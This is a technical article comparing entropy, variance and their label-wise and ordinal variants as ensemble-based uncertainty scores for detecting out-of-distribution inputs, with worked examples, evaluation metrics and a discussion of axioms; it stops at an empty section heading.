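# Entropy, variance and their binary and ordinal variants as scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs with ensembles

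## Ensembles, kinds of uncertainty, and how detection is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. A classifier needs this check because it assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. If a patient has a disease that was absent from the training data, a diagnostic model still returns one of the diseases on its list, often with a high probability. A detector gives each input a score that is meant to be high for OOD inputs and low for in-distribution (ID) ones, and operators can send high-scoring inputs to a human.

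A common way to get a score is to train several classifiers for the same task and measure their combined uncertainty or how far they disagree. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes, while variance measures how widely it spreads along a numerical scale. Each also has a binary (or label-wise) version, which treats every class as its own yes/no question, and an ordinal version for ordered classes. These six measures can rank inputs differently. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) provides the fullest direct comparison, testing all six on 23 tabular datasets, meaning data in rows and columns rather than images or text.

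### One classifier, then several

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as the fields of a loan application, and returns a probability for each of K classes. With three classes, a prediction might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. The average loss is lowest when the probability given to each class equals its frequency among inputs of that kind. A predicted 0.7 can therefore be read as an estimate of that frequency, at least near the training data.

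Classes can be nominal, meaning they have no order, such as cat, horse and lorry, or they can be ordered. Haas and Hüllermeier give credit ratings as an example of ordered classes: poor, fair, good, very good and excellent. Rating an excellent borrower "poor" is a worse mistake than rating them "very good". A plain classifier ignores any order and outputs K probabilities either way. Order can matter only in how those probabilities are combined into a single uncertainty score.

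A prediction of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) from a single classifier is ambiguous. The three classes may be equally likely for this input, or the training data may have contained nothing like it. A single classifier can also predict (1, 0, 0) for an input unlike anything in the training data, and then nothing in the prediction indicates that the input is unfamiliar.

An ensemble is a set of M models, called members, trained for the same task. Identical training would produce identical members, so their training must include some randomness. Where the randomness enters depends on the type of model.

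A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a plain feed-forward neural network made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step, so a different random seed generally produces a different network, one that fits the training data about as well but can make different predictions away from it. Haas and Hüllermeier build their MLP ensembles by varying the seed. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report that ensembles of deep networks commonly have five members and that the gains from adding more shrink.

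Gradient-boosted trees (GBT) get their randomness from the data instead. A decision tree sorts inputs into leaves through a series of tests on the features ("income above 30,000?") and attaches a value to each leaf. Boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each new one to the errors of the sum so far. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko, 2020) describes a simple way to vary the ensemble members, by fitting each new tree to a random subset of the training rows and giving every member its own seed. Haas and Hüllermeier use a subsample rate of 0.5, which fits each tree to a random half of the data. Textbooks also call a single GBT model an ensemble because it is a sum of trees, but here each member is a whole GBT model. Malinin and colleagues use ten members of 1,000 trees each, and Haas and Hüllermeier also use ten GBTs.

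The ensemble's own prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities, class by class:

average prediction = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

Disagreement among ensemble members can reveal an unfamiliar input because all members have to fit the training data, so they tend to agree where there is plenty of it and are free to differ elsewhere. Malinin and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy regression problem. They trained ten boosted models on a 9-by-9 grid of feature values, leaving out a heart-shaped region. Disagreement among the ten models identified that region perfectly.

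The method depends on its members differing. Gillis and Trappenberg point to BatchEnsemble, which saves resources by having members share most of their weights. Its members are nearly identical, and it detects OOD inputs poorly. Malinin and colleagues note that row subsampling does not guarantee that the spread of models matches the uncertainty the data leave about which model is right (in Bayesian terms, the posterior distribution over models).

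### Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is noise in the data. For example, two loan applicants may submit identical forms but only one repays, and collecting more identical forms would not show whether the next applicant will repay. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. Total uncertainty (TU) combines the two. Because a model lacks knowledge about unfamiliar inputs, researchers usually assume that OOD inputs have high EU.

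All six measures turn these words into numbers through one template. Let U be any measure that takes a list of class probabilities and returns a single number. Then:

- TU = U(average prediction)
- AU = average of U(member's prediction) over the M members
- EU = TU − AU

TU applies U to the average of the members' predictions, while AU applies U to each member's prediction and averages the results. Any uncertainty added by averaging the predictions comes from disagreement among the members, and EU, the difference TU − AU, isolates this part. All six measures are concave functions of the probabilities, so the uncertainty of the averaged prediction is never lower than the members' average uncertainty. EU is therefore never negative, and it is zero when all members make the same prediction.

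Each of the six measures has a TU, an AU and an EU, which gives eighteen candidate scores. The choice between entropy and variance is separate from the choice between TU and EU, and it is easy to attribute an effect of one choice to the other.

Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variability can count as either depending on the type of model and the features it receives. In the loan data, for example, variation due to income looks like noise when income is left out, but a model can learn it when income is included.

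A small example shows how the measures differ. An ensemble of two members classifies inputs A, B and C into three ordered classes.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| C | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

On A and B, each member is certain but the two disagree, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. On C, the members make the same prediction, spread across all the classes, so all of it is aleatoric. Any score based on EU must therefore rank C lowest, whatever U is. A score based on TU might rank C highest, because C has the flattest average prediction of the three. A and B differ only in the class the second member predicts, which is the neighbouring class in A and the far end of the scale in B. For nominal classes, that difference depends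 only on how the classes are labelled. Much of what separates the six measures is whether the difference should count when the classes are ordered, and whether it helps detect OOD inputs.

### From a score to a detector

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.45 catches two of the three OOD inputs and wrongly flags one of the four ID inputs. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all three OOD inputs but wrongly flags two ID inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the fraction of OOD inputs caught against the fraction of ID inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold.

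The area under that curve, AUROC, is Gillis and Trappenberg's typical measure of OOD detection. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The OOD input at 0.3 scores higher than two ID inputs, the one at 0.5 higher than three, and the one at 0.7 higher than all four. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

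A different score might give the same seven inputs values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for the ID inputs and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the OOD inputs. It ranks only one of the 12 pairs correctly (0.4 above 0.3), so AUROC is 1/12, or about 0.08. This is much worse than guessing because the ensemble is more confident on OOD inputs than on ID ones. Reversing the sign of the score would raise AUROC to 0.92. But knowing in advance to reverse it requires OOD examples, which a detector's owner usually lacks, and another kind of OOD input may need the opposite sign. AUROC values far below 0.5 occur on real data, including in Haas and Hüllermeier's results.

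AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits a comparison of entropy with variance, which are on different scales. But it averages over the whole ROC curve, and a bank that can review only one application in a hundred cares about just one end of it.

Computing AUROC requires OOD inputs, and real ones are hard to find for tabular data. Malinin and colleagues used substitutes, and Haas and Hüllermeier followed the same procedure. The ID inputs are the dataset's own test set. The OOD inputs are an equal number of rows from Year MSD, a dataset of audio measurements from songs, rescaled with the means and variances of the ID training data. Categorical features get random values. A classifier of wine quality thus has to flag rows of song data. This is an odd test, and it covers only one of the many ways in which an input can be unfamiliar.

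### Scoring a measure on errors

Uncertainty scores are also used to find ID inputs that the model gets wrong, and the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well they do this. To compute it, we sort the test inputs from most to least uncertain and pass them one by one to an oracle that always answers correctly. Plotting the remaining error against the fraction of inputs passed gives the score's curve. Passing inputs in random order gives, on average, a straight line down to zero, while a perfect score would pass all the mistakes first. PRR is the area between the random line and the score's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect curve.

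With four predictions and one mistake, PRR is 1 if the mistake has the highest uncertainty, 1/3 if it comes second, −1/3 if it comes third and −1 if it comes last. Random rejection gives a PRR of 0 on average. When the error is misclassification, PRR equals twice the AUROC minus one, where the AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates mistakes, rather than OOD inputs, from correct predictions. Haas and Hüllermeier also compute PRR for the mean absolute error, which counts how many classes a prediction is off by, so a miss by four steps on the credit scale counts four times as much as a miss by one. A measure can do well on PRR and badly on OOD detection, or the reverse, because detecting a mistake on a borderline loan is a different task from detecting a row of song data.

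### Comparing six measures over many datasets

An AUROC of 0.8 may be high for one dataset and low for another, so averaging raw AUROCs over 23 datasets can mislead. The usual remedy is to rank the six measures on each dataset, from 1 for the best to 6 for the worst, and then average each measure's ranks across datasets. If the measures were equally good, all six averages would be near 3.5.

The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks of k methods over N datasets differ from (k + 1)/2 by more than chance allows. Its statistic is the sum of the squared distances between the average ranks and (k + 1)/2, multiplied by 12N / (k(k + 1)). For six measures and 23 datasets, the multiplier is about 6.6, and the sum must reach about 1.7 to be significant at the 5% level. Average ranks of 2.8, 3.0, 3.4, 3.6, 4.0 and 4.2 give a sum of 1.5, which is just short of significance.

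A significant Friedman test shows that at least some measures differ, but not which ones. To find out, Haas and Hüllermeier run a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each pair of measures. The test takes the difference between the two measures on every dataset, ranks these differences by size while ignoring their sign, and checks whether one measure's wins take up more of the high ranks than chance would explain. Six measures make fifteen pairs, and running fifteen tests at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive. Holm's procedure corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and requiring the first to be no greater than 0.05/15, the second no greater than 0.05/14, and so on. When a p-value fails, that pair and all the remaining pairs count as undecided. The results are shown in a critical difference diagram, which places the measures along a line by average rank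 and uses a bar to join those that the tests could not separate.

An older practice was to compare each pair of methods by the gap between their average ranks. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that the result can depend on which other methods are in the pool. In their example, two algorithms each win on ten of twenty datasets by the same margin. Adding three other algorithms moves the pair's average ranks to 2 and 3.5, a gap that is significant under the rank-gap test, even though the pair's own results are unchanged. They recommend the Wilcoxon test because it uses only the results of the two methods being compared. Positions in the diagrams are still average ranks, so they depend on which measures are in the pool, here six closely related ones.

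Ranks also ignore the size of the difference between methods. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) gives a constructed example in which one method has an accuracy of 0.95 and another 0.50 on twenty datasets, while on twenty more the first has 0.94 and the second 0.95. Both have an average rank of 1.5. The Wilcoxon test recovers part of the lost information because it orders the differences by size, but the diagram's axis shows only average ranks. A bar between two measures means only that 23 datasets were too few to tell them apart, so they may still perform differently.

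## The case for entropy

Entropy is the usual choice among the six measures when the task is classification. It comes from information theory, which assigns a surprise of −log p to an event with probability p. With natural logarithms, used throughout this section, the surprise is 0 for an event that was certain, 0.693 for a fair coin landing heads and 2.303 for a one-in-ten event. Shannon entropy is the average surprise when the classes occur with their predicted probabilities:

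H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

A class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. The prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.802, against a maximum of 1.099 for three classes.

### Splitting entropy in two

With H in the general template, TU is the entropy of the averaged prediction, AU is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and EU is the difference between them. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) derived this difference in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* while working on how to choose which unlabelled input a human should label next. They wanted the input whose label was expected to remove the most uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this reduction directly requires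 measuring the entropy of a distribution over all the parameters, and updating that distribution for every candidate input and every label it might receive.

Their shortcut uses the symmetry of mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. They can compute how much knowing the parameters reduces the entropy of the label, which requires only the entropies of class probabilities, and this equals the reduction in the parameters' entropy from knowing the label. The result is TU minus AU. It is largest where the averaged prediction is uncertain but each individual model is confident, which can happen only if the models disagree. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

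*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses the two terms as measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in regression, with neural networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. In one test, the noise varied with the input, and the training data were plentiful in three clusters but scarce between them. EU was high in the gaps, while TU did not distinguish them. Choosing new training points by EU instead of TU raised the log-likelihood of test data from −1.92 to −1.79 after 150 rounds, and from 0.57 to 1.18 on a simulated control problem. It made almost no difference on a third problem, because EU and TU behaved similarly. These results support separating EU from TU more than they support entropy in particular, and the same paper gives a split based on variance.

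EU can also be written as a distance between the members and their average. Let p_m(k) be the probability that member m gives class k, and let p̄(k) be the average over the M members. Then:

- TU = −Σ_k p̄(k) log p̄(k) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_m(k) log p̄(k)
- AU = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_m(k) log p_m(k)
- EU = TU − AU = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_m(k) log [p_m(k) / p̄(k)]

The first line replaces the p̄(k) in front of the logarithm with the average it stands for. In the last line, the sum over k is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of member m from the average. This is the average extra surprise from relying on p̄ when the classes follow p_m, and it is zero only when the two are the same. EU is therefore the members' average KL divergence from their mean. It is also the mutual information between class and member. If we pick a member at random and draw a class from its prediction, EU is how much knowing the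 class reduces, on average, our uncertainty about which member we picked.

For the three inputs introduced earlier, the values are:

| Input | Average prediction | TU | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| B | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| C | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |

On A and B the average splits evenly between two classes, so TU is log 2, or 0.693. Each member puts all its probability on one class, so AU is zero and EU is also log 2. The KL form gives the same EU, because the average gives each member's class a probability of one half, and each member's divergence from the average is therefore log 2. On C, TU is log 3, and all of it is aleatoric. Real predictions usually have both kinds of uncertainty. Members predicting (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) have the same average as on A, but their TU of 0.693 consists of 0.325 AU and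 0.368 EU.

Two members cannot produce an EU above 0.693. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose et al., 2026) gives the general limit as the logarithm of the number of classes, K, or the number of members, whichever is smaller. TU can reach log K with any number of members, so a detector using TU would flag C before A.

### Why people use it

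The entropy split is exact for every ensemble and has no parameter to tune. All six measures share this exactness, because the template defines EU by subtraction. Entropy's advantage is that the remainder is mutual information, which has its own meaning and a long history in statistics.

Entropy also needs no numerical codes for the classes. The variance of the class number for cats, horses and lorries depends on how they are numbered. Entropy uses only the probabilities, so it applies to any classification task without further assumptions.

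A third argument for entropy comes from the log loss used in training. If the true class follows the distribution p and a forecaster reports q, the expected log loss is H(p) plus the KL divergence of p from q. The lowest expected loss is therefore H(p), reached when q = p. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) generalises this by measuring a decision-maker's uncertainty as the lowest loss they can expect under their own beliefs, given their chosen loss function. For log loss, this measure is Shannon entropy.

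With entropy as the measure, TU is the expected log loss of the ensemble's averaged prediction if labels follow that prediction. AU is the expected loss that would remain if we knew which member was right, and EU is the reduction in expected loss from knowing this. Classifiers are usually trained on log loss, so TU can be compared with the loss on test data. If TU averages 0.2 on ID test inputs but the log loss on those inputs averages 0.6, the ensemble is overconfident. This argument for entropy depends on the case for log loss, because the same reasoning with another loss leads to another measure.

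Finally, most other work uses entropy. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, call it the de facto standard in probabilistic classification, although they propose a rival. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue against relying on it but still describe it as the commonly adopted measure. Using the same measure makes results easier to compare, but entropy's wide use is not evidence that it detects OOD inputs better.

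### The charge that the split misstates noise

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the additive split but doubt that its parts measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One of their objections is based on entropy's upper limit. For a two-class classifier that has seen no data, ideal measures would put both TU and EU at their maximum. If both use the same scale, each equals log 2 (0.693), and subtraction leaves an AU of zero. But the true label may be a coin flip, with a true AU of 0.693. An additive split on a bounded scale can therefore misstate the noise when EU is present. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that, for ideal measures, TU minus EU is at best a lower bound on the true AU.

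Mutual information avoids this problem because it is not at its maximum under ignorance, but Wimmer and colleagues count that as a fault too. Suppose a very large ensemble has members whose probabilities for the first class are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a common way to represent knowing nothing. TU is 0.693, of which 0.5 is AU and only 0.193 is EU (the mutual information), so most of a completely ignorant learner's uncertainty counts as noise. EU reaches its maximum when half the members are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. Wimmer and colleagues therefore describe mutual information as a measure of conflict rather than ignorance.

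Their experiments support the concern about AU. They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets. In three of four cases, the estimated AU started high and fell as the training set grew. The noise in the data does not depend on how much of it a model sees, so part of the estimated AU was lack of knowledge.

Two confident members are enough to reproduce the effect. If one predicts (1, 0) and the other (0.9, 0.1), AU is 0.163 and EU is 0.036. More than four fifths of the uncertainty counts as noise, although AU would be zero if both members predicted (1, 0). Christensen and colleagues show that such cases follow from the geometry of small ensembles. With M members, some combinations of low AU and EU are impossible, and near zero uncertainty, all the possible combinations have more AU than EU. The impossible region extends up to an AU of log(2)/M, which is 0.139 for five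 members and 0.069 for ten, so it shrinks as members are added. They proved the shape of its boundary for two classes and used simulations for more classes.

EU has an upper limit, so mild and severe shifts can receive similar scores once disagreement nears it, as Aldomà and colleagues point out. They also note that entropy stays low if all ensemble members are confidently wrong in the same way. This second problem affects every score computed from the members' predictions, including the other five measures.

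### Replies to the critique

In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) defend the additive split using expected loss. Total uncertainty (TU) is the lowest expected loss the learner can achieve given its beliefs. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the expected loss that would remain if the learner were told the true class probabilities, averaged over what it thinks they might be. Epistemic uncertainty is the extra expected loss from not knowing those probabilities, so it equals TU minus AU. This explains why the parts add up, but AU is still an average over the learner's beliefs, and those beliefs can be far from the true noise.

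That gap may do little harm in OOD detection, because a detector has to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, which it can do without an accurate estimate of the noise. Errors in separating ignorance from noise also don't affect TU, which is computed from the averaged prediction alone, whereas EU omits any ignorance that is counted as noise.

Another reply corrects the critique. Wimmer and colleagues claim that mutual information violates A3, one of the axioms they list for uncertainty measures. For EU, A3 requires that the value not fall when the members' predictions spread further apart while their average stays the same. Sale and colleagues (2023), who include four of the critique's five authors, write that this claim "seems to be incorrect" and prove that mutual information satisfies the requirement.

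Spreading the members' predictions out around the same average leaves TU unchanged, because TU depends only on that average. Entropy is concave, so the spread cannot raise AU, the members' average entropy. EU is TU minus AU, so it stays the same or rises. For example, if two members predict (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0), pushing them apart to full certainty gives the predictions for input A and raises EU from 0.368 to 0.693.

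The counterexample in the critique does not meet the axiom's condition that the average prediction stay the same. It moves from an ensemble with half its members at 0.45 and half at 0.95 to one spread evenly between 0 and 1, which shifts the average from 0.7 to 0.5. EU also rises in this move, from 0.168 to 0.193. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) nevertheless repeats the mistaken claim as a reason to prefer variance. TU does fail a strict version of A3, because it stays constant when predictions spread out around the same average. But this is no reason to prefer another of the six measures, since all of them compute TU from the average prediction alone.

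EU does violate a different requirement. Wimmer and colleagues want it to stay the same when all the members' predictions shift by the same amount. Two members that give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have an EU of 0.020. When both probabilities rise by 0.4, to 0.8 and 1, EU rises to 0.075, although the members are no further apart.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trace this to the choice of loss. They prove that disagreement is unaffected by every such shift only when the underlying loss has a quadratic form, as squared error does. Requiring this property therefore rules out log loss. Under log loss, if the second class occurs, a member that gave the first class probability 0.8 has a loss of 1.609, while a member that gave it probability 1 has an infinite loss. For two classes and members not too far apart, EU is approximately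 the variance of their probabilities divided by 2μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average probability, so the same variance gives a higher EU when μ is near 0 or 1. Experiments are needed to show whether this extra sensitivity helps to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Entropy and the order of the classes

Entropy gives A and B the same TU, AU and EU, although the members are further apart on B if the classes are ordered. Haas and Hüllermeier make the same point with several distributions over ordered classes. These all have an entropy of 1.9 bits (1.3 in natural logarithms), although they should arguably count as increasingly uncertain.

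Entropy gives A and B equal scores because their averaged predictions contain the same three probabilities in a different order, and entropy does not depend on order. Equal scores are correct for nominal classes, but they discard information when the classes are ordered, and rescaling entropy cannot recover it.

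## The case for variance and for measuring one class at a time

Variance depends on how far apart the possible outcomes lie, so it can distinguish inputs A and B, which have the same entropy. But variance is defined only for numbers, and classes are categories. The simplest solution, the measure var, is to code K ordered classes as 1 to K and compute the variance of the class number.

### The variance of the class number

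The mean class of a prediction is the average of the class numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a mean class of 1.4, and its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 0.44.

Let μ_m be the mean class of member m, and let μ be the average of these means over the M members. It is also the mean class of the averaged prediction. Haas and Hüllermeier give the three parts of var as:

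- TU = Σ_k p̄(k) (k − μ)²
- AU = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_m(k) (k − μ_m)²
- EU = (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ)²

AU is the average variance within the members' predictions, and EU is the variance of the members' mean classes. That the two add up to TU is the law of total variance. To see why it holds, pick a member at random and draw a class k from its prediction. The distance of k from the overall mean has two parts:

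k − μ = (k − μ_m) + (μ_m − μ)

Squaring both sides gives (k − μ_m)² + 2(k − μ_m)(μ_m − μ) + (μ_m − μ)² on the right. Averaging over the classes k, weighted by member m's prediction, removes the middle term, because k − μ_m averages to zero and μ_m − μ does not depend on k. Averaging over the members then turns the first term into AU and the last into EU. The left side becomes TU, because a class drawn from the prediction of a randomly chosen member follows the averaged prediction.

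On A, the members' mean classes are 1 and 2, each half a class from μ, so EU is 0.25. On B, they are 1 and 3, each one class from μ, so EU is 1. Doubling the distance between two members that are each certain of their class quadruples EU. On C, both means are 2, so EU is zero and the whole TU of 0.667 is aleatoric.

The EU of var depends only on the members' means, so it can miss disagreement altogether. Suppose one member predicts (0, 1, 0) and the other (1/2, 0, 1/2). They have no class in common, and the entropy-based EU is at its two-member maximum of 0.693. But both have a mean class of 2, so the EU of var is zero, and a detector using it would score this input as if the members agreed perfectly.

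### The assumption of equal distances

Coding classes as 1 to K also makes all adjacent classes equally far apart. With credit ratings, the gap between poor and fair counts the same as the gap between very good and excellent, although a lender may care much more about one than the other. Haas and Hüllermeier accept equal spacing as an approximation in some cases but call it disputable in general.

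The choice of codes can change which input looks more uncertain. Suppose one member is certain that an input D belongs to class 2 and the other is certain that it belongs to class 3. With the codes 1, 2 and 3, A and D both score 0.25. The codes 1, 2 and 5 keep the classes in the same order, but D now scores 2.25 while A stays at 0.25. Nominal classes have no natural order, so any numbering of them is arbitrary.

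### One yes/no question per class

A yes/no question avoids the problem because it has only one gap, between its two answers. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes. Using any other pair of distinct numbers multiplies every variance by the same constant, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

In December 2023, Sale and colleagues used this to bring variance to classification without numbering the classes. They replace the question "which class is it?" with K questions of the form "is it class k?", compute the variance for each, and add up the results. They call the measure simply variance-based, but it is bin-var rather than var:

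- TU = Σ_k p̄(k) (1 − p̄(k))
- AU = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_m(k) (1 − p_m(k))
- EU = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k (p_m(k) − p̄(k))²

The law of total variance applies separately to the yes-or-no question for each class, so the parts still sum to the total. For each class, EU is the variance of its probability across the members. Summed over the classes, TU is the chance that two classes drawn independently from the averaged prediction differ.

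A follow-up by Sale and colleagues in June 2024 applied the same construction to other losses, including the log loss, which leads to bin-ent. Let h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) be the entropy of a yes/no question. Then:

- TU = Σ_k h(p̄(k))
- AU = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k h(p_m(k))
- EU = TU − AU

The "yes" terms in these sums add up to ordinary entropy. What bin-ent adds is the "no" terms, −(1 − p) log(1 − p) for each class. The total uncertainties of the three example inputs are:

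| Input | Average prediction | var | bin-var | bin-ent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.386 |
| B | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.386 |
| C | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.910 |

When A, B and C are ranked by total uncertainty (TU), variance puts B first and A last, while entropy and both label-wise measures put C first and tie A with B.

With only two classes, the label-wise versions give the same AUROC as the original measures. The questions "is it class 1?" and "is it class 2?" have the same uncertainty, so bin-ent is twice ent and bin-var is twice var, and doubling a score doesn't change its AUROC. A measure and its label-wise version can perform differently only when there are three or more classes.

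Bin-var and bin-ent are also more alike than they look from their formulas. Alamri and colleagues prove that the entropy split and the variance split are the same law of total variance, with distance measured by KL divergence for entropy (log loss) and by squared difference for variance (squared loss). They also show that if every member's probability for a yes/no question lies between ε and 1 − ε, the entropy-based EU is between 2 and 1/(2ε(1 − ε)) times the variance of those probabilities.

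These limits also hold for bin-ent and bin-var, which are sums over the classes. If all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the EU of bin-ent is between 2 and about 5.6 times that of bin-var, so the two measures rank any two inputs in the same order if the inputs' bin-var scores differ by a factor of more than 2.8. If the probabilities can go down to 0.01 and up to 0.99, that factor rises to about 25. The measures can therefore disagree most where members give some classes probabilities close to 0 or 1, as confident classifiers often do.

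### What the axioms require

Much of the argument for label-wise variance rests on axioms, which are properties that any good measure of uncertainty should arguably have. Wimmer and colleagues proposed axioms A0 to A5 in their critique of entropy, and Sale and colleagues added A6 and A7. The axioms concern a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible predictions. An ensemble approximates this distribution with M equally weighted predictions.

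| Axiom | Requirement | bin-var | bin-ent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | TU, AU and EU are never negative | yes | yes |
| A1 | EU is zero if, and only if, all members make the same prediction | yes | yes |
| A2 | EU and TU are highest when belief is spread evenly over all possible predictions | TU only | TU only |
| A3 | Spreading the members out around the same average raises EU and TU, or at least does not lower them | yes | yes |
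| A4 | Shifting all members equally towards the even prediction raises AU and TU | yes | TU only |
| A5 | Shifting all members equally in any direction leaves EU unchanged | yes | no |
| A6 | AU is zero when every member is certain of some class | yes | yes |
| A7 | The uncertainty over all classes is no greater than the sum over two groups of classes | yes | yes |

The 2024 theorem states the strict version of A3, in which the value has to rise, but its proof establishes this only for EU and proves just the weak version for TU. A7 holds trivially for any label-wise measure, because the sum over all classes equals the sums over the two groups added together.

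Bin-var's advantage over bin-ent is that it satisfies A5 and the AU part of A4. In the earlier example, where two members move from probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 1, bin-var's EU stays at 0.02, while bin-ent's rises from 0.040 to 0.150. Sale and colleagues, in the 2023 proposal, argue that EU should stay the same because the shift doesn't change the ensemble's knowledge. If EU did change, they would expect it to fall as predictions approach certainty, whereas bin-ent's EU rises.

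Bin-ent's failure on A4 is milder. Suppose one member gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.05 and four others give it 0.65, for an average of 0.53. Lowering all five by 0.02 brings the average closer to one half, yet AU falls from 1.115 to 1.108, because the entropy of the member near zero drops by more than the entropies of the other four rise combined. With bin-var, any such shift raises TU and leaves EU unchanged, so AU must rise.

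Variance does not satisfy the axioms in general. With three or more classes, var violates A1 because its EU can be zero when members disagree. It also violates A4 because moving the prediction (1/2, 0, 1/2) towards the uniform prediction lowers its variance. Under A4, the uniform prediction is the most uncertain, which is natural for nominal classes but debatable for ordered ones.

The axioms also don't show which measure detects unfamiliar inputs best. Alamri and colleagues question the axioms' role altogether. They argue that an uncertainty measure follows from the choice of model and loss, so someone with good reasons to use log loss has no separate reason to want A5.

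### The dispute over complete ignorance

Neither label-wise measure meets A2 for EU. With two classes and belief spread evenly over all possible predictions, bin-var gives a TU of 0.5, of which 0.333 is AU and 0.167 is EU. Two thirds of the uncertainty therefore counts as noise, compared with 72% under entropy.

No measure built on the common template can satisfy A2. If each member is certain of one class, and the classes occur in the right proportions, the members have the same average prediction as the evenly spread belief and hence the same TU. Their AU is zero, so their EU equals the full TU. The evenly spread belief has some AU, so its EU is lower. Because all six measures fail A2, it cannot be used to choose between them.

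Whether A2 is reasonable is disputed. Wimmer and colleagues defend it by comparing the evenly spread belief with one split equally between certainty of one class and certainty of the other. They argue that the split belief reflects more knowledge, because it rules out all probabilities in between, and so should have a lower EU.

In a separate 2023 paper on measures based on distances between distributions, Sale and colleagues take the opposite view and note that it differs from Wimmer's. If every candidate prediction gives some class a probability of 1, none of the uncertainty is due to noise, so all of it is epistemic. Among such beliefs, they require EU to be highest when the predictions are divided equally among all K classes. Bin-var and bin-ent meet this requirement, but var does not, because it gives an equal split over three classes an EU of 0.667 and gives B, which is split between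 the two ends of the scale, an EU of 1.

A more basic objection is that a single probability distribution may be unable to express ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues themselves report the objection that a uniform distribution looks the same whether the learner knows nothing or knows that all outcomes are equally likely. Sale and colleagues, in the paper that introduced bin-var, describe A2 as generally hard to satisfy and "not without controversy".

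For a detector, the disagreement is about which of two ensembles should get the higher score: one whose members are each sure of a different class, or one whose predictions are scattered over every level of confidence. All of the label-wise EU scores are higher for the first. That seems defensible, since members are unlikely to be sure of different classes on inputs that the training data covered well, but this is a guess about how ensembles behave, and an axiom can't establish it.

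### The cost for rare classes

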